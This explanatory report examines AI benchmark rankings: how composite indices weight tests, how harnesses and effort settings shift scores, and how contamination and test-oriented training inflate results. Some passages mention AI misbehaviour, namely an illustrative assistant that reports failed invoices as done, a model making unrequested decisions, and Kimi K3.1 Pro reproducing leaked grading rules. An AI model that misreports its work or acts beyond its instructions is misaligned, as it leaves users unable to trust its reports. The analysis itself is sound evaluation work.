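# Public benchmark rankings of AI models and practitioners' judgements of taste and reliability

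## What the rankings claim and what practitioners dispute

Public rankings order large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, by their scores on standard tests or by how often people prefer their answers. Developers, companies and journalists use these rankings to keep up with a fast-moving field. Practitioners, who use the models for real work and judge them by the results, often rank them differently. They disagree with the public rankings most about taste (how well a model chooses when its instructions leave the choice open) and reliability (how far it can be trusted to work unsupervised).

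The Chinese company Moonshot AI set off a typical dispute when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranks it fourth among 215 models, three points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no model with downloadable parameters had scored so well against the best before. Franzen (2026) wrote in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, on the technology site VentureBeat, that it "looks to be a historic release".

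Many people who tried the model were less impressed. In the podcast episode *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) said that when he asked for impressions on social media, many replies were along the lines of "This seems not great", while others thought the model was fine. His co-host Florian Brand, who works on evaluations, said that earlier Kimi models had always lived up to expectations and that this release was odd by comparison. Four days after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to a new version of its index with a different mix of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Opus 5.5 scored 58, which widened the gap between them from three points to twelve with no new release of either model in between.

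### Three kinds of ranking

The simplest ranking comes from a single benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, consists of 66 tasks that a model must carry out by typing commands into a computer terminal. Automated tests mark each attempt as passed or failed. Other benchmarks use a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria that a person or another model uses to grade the work. Many benchmarks come from companies with an interest in the kind of work they test. For example, the coding company Cognition publishes FrontierCode, and Zapier, which sells software for automating office tasks, publishes AutomationBench. Model developers also pick which benchmarks appear in the tables in their launch announcements. A benchmark result shows only that a model solved a certain share of certain tasks under certain conditions.

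A composite index combines weighted scores from several benchmarks into one number, which supports a broader claim than a single benchmark score does. The most prominent example is the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis concedes in its methodology that the index may not apply to every use, but calls it a "more useful synthesis comparison" than any other metric in existence.

Vote-based leaderboards rank models without a fixed test. On the best-known one, LMArena (earlier Chatbot Arena), a visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The operators turn the votes into Elo scores, which imply how likely one model is to beat another. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, the software engineer Goedecke recalls that he first thought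 this was the best possible method because there was no set of questions to leak. He changed his mind as the rankings drifted away from what people generally considered the strongest models. Votes capture needs that are hard to write into a test, according to the conference AI Engineer (2026) in its notes on a talk about evaluation. The conference also warns there that a fluent, helpful-sounding answer can hide a failure of judgement, and a voter in a hurry may well reward such an answer.

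Several groups rely on these rankings. Artificial Analysis (2026) named developers as the intended users when it updated its index in August. Businesses use such scores to decide which system to deploy, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reported a new top score as market news, and mentioned that Artificial Analysis had evaluated the model for Anthropic before its release. Small differences in score get a good deal of weight. In July Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, came within three points of the leader. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* presented this and the model's lower price as a reason for developers not to default to the top closed models.

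Some people use the rankings more cautiously. In *AA Intelligence Index*, the researcher Raschka (2026) includes index scores in his gallery of model designs as "a broad check on a model release". He adds that one cannot tell from a difference in score which part of a model's design or training caused it.

### What stands behind a score

Rankings list models by name, but testers measure each model in a particular set-up. Practitioners who disagree with a result have usually used the model in a different one.

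The harness, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and working loop during a task, is part of the set-up. Artificial Analysis runs some of its office tasks in its own harness, where the model has no internet access and cannot ask the user questions. A programmer is more likely to use the same model in a product such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and to interrupt it often. Harnesses and other test conditions can shift results enough to reorder close competitors. In Moonshot's own results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Franzen reports that Artificial Analysis measured Kimi at 67% and ranked it ahead of Opus.

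Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation a model uses before and while answering, also matters. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, offers low, medium and max levels. Leaderboards tend to feature the highest level. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, now leads the index at 65, but it earned that score at its maximum setting, and the score does not measure its performance at cheaper settings. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports an average price of $26.54 and an average time of 44 minutes per index task at the maximum setting.

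If a model's training data contains benchmark tasks or answers, which researchers call contamination, the model may recall a solution instead of working it out. Some publishers therefore use a private test set, withholding tasks or answers from the public so that developers cannot train models on them. However, outsiders then cannot inspect the tasks for errors or check whether they resemble real work.

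Models also differ in whether they are open-weight or closed. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model using its weights, the numerical values it acquired in training. A closed model is available only through its developer's products or programming interface. Kimi K3.1 Pro was in effect closed for its first twelve days, until Moonshot posted the weights on 4 November (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Commentators often express the gap between the two groups as a lag, the number of months between a closed model reaching a given level and an open-weight model matching it. The lag depends heavily on the measure used, which makes open-weight models a good place to look for disagreement between rankings and users.

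Governments and investors follow that distance closely. CSIS's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face, Kimi K3's "DeepSeek Moment"*, a podcast from a Washington think tank, discussed Kimi K3 alongside export controls. Krohn said in *Kimi K3* that the launch had rattled investors and started some price competition among American labs. Test scores were only part of the reason, since the model was also cheap and its weights were about to become public.

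### Taste and reliability

Taste here means the ability to choose well, as an expert in the field would judge it, among options that all satisfy the explicit instructions. Suppose an online shop charges the wrong tax on discounted orders, and two models each write a patch. One adds a special case to the checkout page. The other corrects the mistake in the shared function that every page uses to calculate tax. Both patches fix the bug and pass the tests. An experienced maintainer would prefer the second, because the first leaves two versions of the same calculation that will eventually give different results.

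In *Are we in a GPT-4-style leap that evals can't see?*, Alderson found that most models could build a working prototype of a website, but that their designs were plain, full of emojis and much alike whatever the project. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model whose designs he thought were good. He knew of no standard benchmark that would have picked up the difference, and suggested that a panel of designers could rank screenshots.

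Reliability covers how consistently a model succeeds over repeated and varied attempts, and how it behaves when it fails. For example, two assistants might each process 80 out of 100 invoices correctly. The first always fails on handwritten invoices and reports that it could not read them, so an accountant can set those aside and trust the rest. The second fails on a different 20 each time and reports all 100 as done. Their average scores are the same, but the accountant has to check every invoice the second assistant processes, which removes most of the reason for using it.

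Practitioners tend to describe reliability by how much supervision a model needs. Alderson at first noticed no difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. Over a week of use, he realised he could leave Opus alone for an hour or more on jobs where he would have had to "babysit" Sonnet. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach (2026) changed only the model in his usual harness. K3 worked well enough that he forgot he was using it, yet he still preferred Opus for difficult work. He wrote that Opus was better at stopping at the right point and less likely to make "an energetic decision I did not ask for". These are single users' reports without controls, but they show the sort of thing users have in mind when they call a model better. Little of it would appear in the share of isolated tasks that a model passes.

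### "Big model smell"

Users say a model has "big model smell" when it seems to have depth beyond its scores. Goedecke's *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good* describes this as the intangible sense, after some time with a model, of whether it is any good. The phrase alludes to the number of parameters in a model. In a comment on *On GPT-4.5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader recalls complaints that OpenAI's faster and smaller successors to the original GPT-4 were losing the smell.

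GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest chat model at the time, shows why the idea caught on. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet* noted that it scored below models released months earlier. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) instead advertised more natural conversation, broader knowledge and a better grasp of what the user intended. A company has good reason to stress these qualities when the scores disappoint, so the announcement is weak evidence that the model had them.

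Test scores follow size only loosely. In August 2026 the open-weight model Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point less than two models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Willison (2026), in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”*, called the small model "truly astonishing" because of this result. Either the extra parameters added almost nothing, or they improved something that the index hardly measures. Size alone cannot explain the "smell" either. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and still got a mixed reception. Lambert thought that its predecessor felt like a big model, though an unfinished one, and that the new version was perhaps slightly "RL fried", meaning that too much reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful attempts) had spoiled it.

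### Three different claims

People who say that a model "isn't as good as its benchmarks" may mean any of three things. All three could be true of the same model, but each needs different evidence.

**The scores are inflated.** On this view, a model would do worse on new tasks of the same kind, graded in the same way. Goedecke argues that we should expect this because test results affect the fortunes of the companies that build the models. Even a company that never trains on the test questions can raise its score by training on similar material. He also suspects that no large company releases a model until it has found some set of tests on which the model beats its competitors. If so, strong launch scores carry little information. Comparing results on public tasks with results on new or private tasks of equal difficulty would help test the claim, while users' opinions provide little evidence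 either way.

**The scores are accurate but measure something else.** In this case the model can do the benchmark's tasks, and would succeed on new ones like them, but the practitioner needs something different. Goedecke notes that the well-known SWE-Bench coding tests use only Python, and that the open-source projects from which such tests draw their tasks often differ from the code most programmers work on. An average can mislead in the same way. When Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind Opus 5.5 overall, it was ahead on business-software workflows, 73% to 70%, and well behind on a set of hard academic questions, 52% to 61%. A physicist and an office manager could have disagreed about which model was better and both been right. A private test set doesn't solve this problem if its tasks are the same kind as the public ones. Solving it requires different tasks or grading methods, such as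 expert judgement of finished work, repeated runs, or long sessions with a user present.

**The users are wrong.** Users' impressions can depend more on a model's manner than on its ability. Willison quotes the writer Thane Ruthenis, who guessed that much of the affection for one version of Claude Sonnet came from its more appealing personality. Ruthenis had also admired an AI research tool's summaries until he found that the prose was pleasant but the content was poor. First impressions can also be too harsh. GPT-5 had a very negative reception, and Goedecke took three months to conclude that it was a strong model for coding. He thinks the deeper problem is that people struggle to judge a system that knows more than they do. A weak chess player loses to both a 1980s program and a modern one, and cannot tell how much stronger the modern one is. Testing this third claim requires hiding the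 models' names from users or checking their verdicts against how the work turned out.

Users can disagree about models without any of them being mistaken. Bochinski (2026) reports in *The Kimi K3 Moment* that he ran Kimi K3 beside Claude on his normal coding work and could not tell them apart, while Dubach preferred Opus for the hardest work. If the models differ only on the hardest work, the two reports are consistent.

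The fall of Kimi K3.1 Pro from three points behind to twelve shows how hard it is to tell the claims apart after the fact. Artificial Analysis built 60% of the new index on private test sets or held-out answers, so the fall would be expected if the earlier score was inflated. But the firm also changed the subjects tested. It dropped a test of office work on which Kimi had almost matched Opus, and gave a 15% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, a public benchmark of scientific computing. By Moonshot's own figures, Kimi trailed Opus on that benchmark by 25 points, which at that weight produces a gap of nearly four points without any inflation. The users who told Lambert that the model seemed "not great" did so before the new scores came out, which makes their judgement slightly more credible. But they had chosen to answer a social media post, in a week when an uncorroborated allegation that Moonshot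 had paid for undisclosed promotion was circulating on the same network.

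## How a composite index turns many tests into one rank

The calculation that put Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve points behind Claude Opus 5.5 is simple enough to follow by hand. Artificial Analysis runs a model on nine tests, converts each result to a scale from 0 to 100, multiplies it by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Every step involves choices, and because only a point or two separates some of the leading models, other equally reasonable choices could change their order.

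### Nine tests and their weights

Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026. The index has four categories, each worth 25% of the total.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight | Tasks × attempts | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produces files for simulated business projects | 15% | 91 × 1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1812 Elo) |
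| | AutomationBench-AA | Carries out workflows across simulated office software | 5% | 657 × 1 | Gemini 4 Argon (78%) |
| | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% | 100 × 5 | Muse Wonder Full (33%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of real open-source projects | 15% | 132 × 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 (46%) |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes computing tasks in a terminal | 10% | 66 × 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (67%) |
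| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out scientific computing in a terminal | 15% | 70 × 3 | GPT-6 Astra (63%) |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% | 40 × 5 | GPT-6 Astra (72%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answers factual questions or admits ignorance | 15% | 3,000 × 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 (net score 48) |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answers hard academic questions | 10% | 1,000 × 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 (68%) |

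The firm has revised this version once. In November it adopted the CritPt team's improvements to that test's grading, regraded every model on it and issued version 5.0.1. The weights stayed the same. Opus 5.5 now scores 59 instead of 58, probably because of the regrading.

Most of the tests produce a percentage, which goes directly into the sum. Some are scored so strictly that a small improvement in the work can double the percentage. On GDP.pdf, for example, an attempt counts only if it meets every criterion for its task, and the average task has about thirteen. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about a quarter of its attempts. At 95%, it would pass about half.

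AA-Omniscience contributes two scores to the index. The share of correct answers has a weight of 10%, and the "non-hallucination rate" has a weight of 5%. The non-hallucination rate is 100% minus the rate at which a model guesses when it does not know the answer.

AA-Briefcase has to be converted, because its result is an Elo score. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1:

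contribution to the index = 15 × (Elo − 500) / 2,000

Under the formula, a 100-point lead, which implies a win rate of about 64%, adds 15 × 100 / 2,000 = 0.75 index points. A 400-point lead, which implies winning ten contests out of eleven, adds three. The leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, has 1812 points, and the reference model, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, is fixed at 1000. That difference implies that Sonnet would win about 99% of the time, but it adds only about six index points.

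The 64% is approximate. Artificial Analysis merges three kinds of comparison into the Elo score, and its statistical model allows for judges who sometimes pick the worse submission, so the actual verdicts would be a little closer to even. The firm also freezes each model's Elo for the index on the day it adds the model, but the Elo on the model's own page can change afterwards.

The last step combines the category scores into one number. Raschka recorded scores for Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. The average of the four is 26.05, and the official total was 26.0. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same rank, despite scoring much lower on knowledge work and twice as high on science.

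### How much a one-point lead means

Because the tests differ in size, a single task counts for much more in some tests than in others. One HLE-Diamond question is worth a hundredth of an index point, one Terminal-Bench-Science task is worth about a fifth of a point, and one CritPt problem is worth a quarter. A model that solves four more CritPt problems than another model, and scores the same on every other test, leads by a full point.

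Scores on small tests also vary more by chance. With 70 tasks, a score near 60% on Terminal-Bench-Science has a standard error of three to six percentage points, depending on how often a model's three attempts at the same task agree. At a weight of 15%, this test alone contributes a standard error of 0.5 to 0.9 points to the index. Models attempt the same tasks, so the difference between two models is usually more certain than either score. Still, a one-point lead on the index is weak evidence that a model is better.

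Some uncertainty comes from the marking, at least part of which is done by language models on five of the nine tests. Those five carry 60% of the weight. On four of them, the judge is a single OpenAI model. On the fifth, AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies to reduce any bias towards submissions from the judge's own model family. There is little room for such bias when a judge only compares a short answer with the correct one, as on HLE-Diamond, but more when it applies a rubric to a code change.

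Answer keys can be wrong as well. When Artificial Analysis revised a test of reading long documents in September, it corrected the answer keys for 16 of the 100 questions. The test made up 5% of the index, so those 16 questions were worth 0.8 index points.

### How weights decide the order

When version 5 came out, Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra followed with 57. Artificial Analysis reported both models' results on four tests that together make up half of the index.

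| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 42% | Opus +0.6 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 64% | Opus +0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 63% | Astra +0.6 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61% | 72% | Astra +1.1 |
| Weighted average of the four | | 57.3% | 58.7% | Astra +0.7 |

Astra is ahead on this half of the index. Opus ranks first because of the other half, where it must have led by about 1.7 index points. However, Astra's 72% on CritPt came at high reasoning effort, while its other figures, including its index score of 57, came at maximum effort. If Astra scored 65% or less on CritPt at maximum effort, its lead on the four tests disappears.

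If the published figures are accurate, changing the category weights alone could reverse the ranking. Astra would tie with Opus if Artificial Analysis raised the weight of science from 25% to about 35% and reduced the other three weights in proportion. Any higher weight for science would put Astra first.

The choice of questions within a test can also act like a weight. The full CritPt v2 has 70 problems, but Artificial Analysis leaves out the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. If Opus and Astra both solve those 30 every time, their gap of eleven percentage points on the other 40 would shrink to about six on the full set. Leaving out easy problems makes sense when the aim is to separate the best models, but the size of a gap then depends partly on how many are removed.

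The weights matter even more for qualities that have a small share of the index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, has a hallucination rate of 59%, meaning that it usually guessed on the factual questions it could not answer correctly. The model still ranks second, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Avoiding such guesses has a weight of only 5%, so if the model stopped making them altogether and nothing else changed, it would gain just under three points. Someone who relies on a model for facts without checking them might well give this quality more weight.

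Artificial Analysis has changed its weights over time. The category now called knowledge work, formerly "agents", counted for 25% in January 2026, 34% from June, 30% in September and 25% again from October. The latest figure includes GDP.pdf, which the firm moved from another category.

Artificial Analysis also publishes separate indices for professions such as law, medicine and finance, in effect accepting that the best weights depend on the job. It weights each capability by how often the profession's work requires it, using a classification of work activities in the style of O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. In the finance index, knowledge of business subjects has a weight of 30%.

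There is no agreement on how to choose the tests. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that choosing fields by their share of the economy, or from O*NET, is a mistake, because AI affects some fields far more than others. Their GDPx benchmark for the research firm SemiAnalysis has 206 tasks from the eleven fields they consider most valuable for advanced models, including chip design, quantitative trading and biology. GDPx ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, while the Artificial Analysis index ranks Fable 5.2 first. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues call GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering, so the GDPx rank alone would be a poor guide for a reader who needs a model for that work.

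### New versions of the index

Artificial Analysis issued nine versions of its index, including minor ones, between January and November 2026. One good reason to change the index is that a test no longer separates the leading models once most of them score near the top. The firm dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, in September for this reason. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that the same version also gave more weight to private test sets, to stop developers from gaming the index. The firm added that it had delayed changes to keep the index stable while several major models came out.

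The drawback is that scores from different versions are not comparable, and even the order of two models can change. On 3 September, the day before that announcement, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra 61 points, five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. In October, version 5 ranked Astra second with 57 points and Fable 5.1 no higher than third.

When the index changes version, older models take time to get new scores. On 2 November, Raschka found Artificial Analysis pages for 87 of the models in his gallery, but only 15 of those had a version 5 total. He shows scores from the old and new versions on separate cards because a difference between them may come from the tests as well as the models. Artificial Analysis has launched a Progress Index to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

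### One model, several scores

Reasoning effort strongly affects a model's rank. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, and costs $10.04 per index task at maximum compared with $0.98 at low. GPT-6 Astra's score varies less. Artificial Analysis lists it at 43 on low, 52 on medium, 55 on the next two settings and 57 on max, so most of the improvement comes between low and medium.

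This can reverse the ranking for anyone with a limited budget. At the top settings, Opus leads GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, by three points. But Sol scores 55 at maximum effort for $1.27 per task, while Opus at low effort scores 35 for a little over a dollar. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, scores 36 at maximum effort, one point more than Opus at low effort. A user who finds Opus disappointing at a cheap setting may be describing it accurately without contradicting the leaderboard.

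The effort setting also affects scores more under version 5 than before. The difference between the lowest and highest settings grew from 20 to 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol, so comparisons at maximum effort are now a poorer guide to performance at everyday settings.

A tested configuration can include more than the effort level. Artificial Analysis lists the current leader as "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)", where "fallback" apparently refers to a second model that takes over some requests. This configuration produced 275 million tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) across the index, compared with a median of 73 million.

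### The harness

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same software on a given test, so that differences in score reflect the models and not their tools. It uses Stirrup, its own open-source harness, for AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and CritPt. For the two Terminal-Bench tests it uses mini-swe-agent, a simple open-source harness that lets the model enter commands and receive the results. The models have no tools on HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf.

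These set-ups involve many small decisions. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a model can take up to 500 steps and sees the full record of its work, with nothing summarised. On Terminal-Bench-Science, each command must finish within 30 seconds, so the model has to run longer calculations in the background. For GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis extracts the text and images itself instead of using model providers' document features. It argues that those features would mix the providers' product decisions into a comparison of models. That is fair if the aim is to compare models, but a customer buys the product, including those features, and may get better or worse results with them.

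The clearest evidence of how much a harness can affect a score comes from one model on one benchmark. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, describes two runs on a set of unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules the model must work out. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own system, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The second run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the first.

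A difference of 37 percentage points is probably near the upper end of what to expect. In these environments, a model must remember what it has learnt over many steps, so losing its earlier reasoning hurts its performance a lot. The harness makes little difference on a test such as HLE-Diamond, where a model answers each question once and without tools. Long programming sessions are more like these environments than like HLE-Diamond, and they are also where practitioners most often disagree with the rankings.

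Artificial Analysis addresses part of this problem with a second ranking, the Coding Agent Index, which tests models inside the products that programmers use, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The two indices often give different results. In September, Artificial Analysis found GPT-6 Astra level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Intelligence Index. On the Coding Agent Index, Astra running in Codex scored two points higher than Sol and used a third as many tokens.

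The opposite happened in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points over GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index but none on the Coding Agent Index. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on the first and lost three on the second. Artificial Analysis traced that loss to a test of answering questions about code, on which the new model left out key facts more often. The two indices use different tasks as well as different harnesses, so these results do not isolate the harness's effect. But they do show that a programmer could upgrade to a higher-ranked model and correctly observe no improvement, or even a decline.

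### Equal scores from unlike models

The small open-weight model Qwen 3.8 scored 52 in August, which greatly impressed Willison. It came within a point of the far larger GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum effort. These results raise a different difficulty, because readers could easily conclude from them that the small model was as good as the large ones for nearly every purpose.

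A weighted sum does not support that conclusion, because a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. Small models generally remember fewer facts than large ones, but factual accuracy had a weight of only 8% in the version of the index used in August. A model could answer 30 percentage points fewer of the factual questions than a rival and lose just 2.4 index points, which it could regain with slightly better coding. It could also regain some by admitting when it didn't know an answer, since the non-hallucination rate was weighted separately. Readers cannot tell from the total whether Qwen 3.8 offset weaknesses in this way or matched the larger models throughout.

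Qwen 3.8's score on version 5 would be informative, since that version has harder tasks and more private ones, but Artificial Analysis does not appear to have published one. When version 5 came out, the two best models with released weights were GLM-5.3 and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and no such model scored above 32. If Artificial Analysis had tested Qwen 3.8 by then, it scored 32 or less. That would not show that its August score of 52 was inflated, because GLM and DeepSeek models also score far lower on the new version. But a score of 52 has little meaning apart from the version of the index that produced it.

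### Fitting ability and difficulty together

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines tests without choosing their weights by hand. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model can be ranked without results from all of them. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper Epoch wrote with Google DeepMind researchers and with funding from that company. Google DeepMind's models appear in such rankings, but Epoch says the index is its own independent product.

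The approach adapts item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. Epoch compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

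Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once from the table of known scores, which lets it compare models that took different tests. Suppose model A scores 80% on an easy benchmark, model B scores 40% on a hard one, and a third model scores 60% on the easy benchmark and 10% on the hard one. A is somewhat better than the third model, and B is much better. If the two benchmarks have the same slope, the equation gives B a higher capability than A, although a simple average would favour A.

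The scale has no natural units, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes provide little information about its capability. The fit also gives every model except the two reference models a 90% credible interval, which should contain the model's capability with 90% probability if the assumptions hold. Unlike the Artificial Analysis index, this scale does not restart when testers add a harder benchmark.

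People still influence the index by choosing which benchmarks to include. If Epoch added ten mathematics tests, the measure of "general capability" would depend more on mathematics, even though nobody had set a weight.

The larger limitation is that each model gets a single capability number. Since every slope is positive, the equation predicts that the model with the higher number will do better on every benchmark. It treats any departure as noise, even if the departure follows a pattern. Lee shows such a pattern in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra has an overall ECI of 166 and Fable 5.1 has 164. When Epoch fits separate scales for two fields, Astra sets a record of 170 in mathematics but trails Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering, so a programmer who followed the overall ranking would have picked the weaker model for programming.

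The overall difference of two points is also modest. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 165, the equation gives Astra an expected lead of four percentage points if the slope is 0.08 and about ten if it is 0.21. In early September, the Artificial Analysis index, another composite, had placed the same two models in the opposite order, with Fable 5.1 five points ahead.

The ranking of a wide range of models is more stable than the distances between them. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used a broadly similar method to estimate the quality of AI models from 4,605 benchmark scores and measure how fast the price of a given quality was falling. When Zhu left out benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, the ranking barely changed (agreement was 0.998, where 1 is perfect). But the estimated yearly change in price moved by 0.49 log points, a large shift relative to the original estimate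 of 0.73, because the spacing between models had changed. High agreement is easy to achieve across a wide range of models, since hardly any method would place a weak model above a strong one. Even when agreement is this high, a few of the leading models can swap places, and readers care most about comparisons among those.

Neither composite defines what counts as good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's work and judged the results by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None of the six met it, including the two models at the top of the ECI.

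## How training towards public tests raises scores

Developers know which public tests their customers look at, and a model's score on a test can rise faster than its general ability in four ways. Test answers may leak into the training data. The developer may train the model on tasks that closely resemble the test. It may also choose between versions of the model by their benchmark results, or publish only the benchmarks and settings that favour the model. A composite index is calculated as if each test score were a fair measure of the skill it is named after.

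### Leaked answers

Benchmark questions often leak into training data by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where people copy and discuss the questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes how the company tries to keep such text out. The company removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, longer documents that shared many 20-token sequences with a benchmark, and anything with a "canary string", a marker that benchmark authors add to text that developers should not train on.

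Rephrased questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, still got into the training data, along with their solutions. On one question, the model reached the fraction 27,903/32,768 and only had to add the numerator and denominator. It wrote 237, the correct answer to the question, instead of their sum, 60,671. Anthropic warned that leaks might have inflated the model's AIME score of about 93%.

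Outsiders have fewer ways to find leaks. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that they can search the training data only if the developer has published it, and that a search for matching text misses paraphrases, which also raise scores. The most convincing sign of a leak is a model that reproduces test material that was not in its prompt.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), by the research group GAIR, looked for this in four open-weight base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote out the next questions in the test with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the programming test HumanEval, including a typing error in one problem, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics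 problems. A DeepSeek model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 1% of GSM8K.

The researchers then marked every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. This overstates how much the leak inflated its scores, because ERNIE could surely have solved some of those questions anyway. The published figures imply that it correctly answered about 92% of the GSM8K questions it had recited and about 86% of the rest. If the rest were equally hard and new to the model, the leak raised its GSM8K score by only about five points. They may not have been new, though, since a model can learn from a question without being able to recite it.

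Grading rules can leak too. Terminal-Bench 4.0 checks a model's work with hidden tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a study in which Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from those tests in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor, K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

The GAIR researchers repeated the study and found such rules on 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for K3. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without giving vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges from the hidden test. A musician might guess similar ranges, so the difference between the two models is better evidence than any single example.

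Terminal-Bench 4.0 makes up a tenth of the Artificial Analysis index (version 5). If Kimi K3.1 Pro passed those nine tasks only because it knew the rules, the leak added about 1.4 points to its index score, which is small compared with its twelve-point gap behind Opus 5.5.

Closed models are harder to check. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) presents a method that needs only a model's outputs, but it involves writing the beginning of the model's answer, which some providers no longer allow. The paper also says that such evidence alone cannot prove that a developer trained on particular data. Open-weight models may look worse than closed ones partly because researchers can examine them more closely.

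### Training on similar tasks

A developer can also write or generate thousands of tasks that resemble those in a benchmark and train a model on them, without including any test answers. Some of the improvement may be real, since a model that practises fixing bugs should get better at fixing bugs. The score becomes misleading when the improvement depends on features of the test that real work does not share, such as a certain format or grading style.

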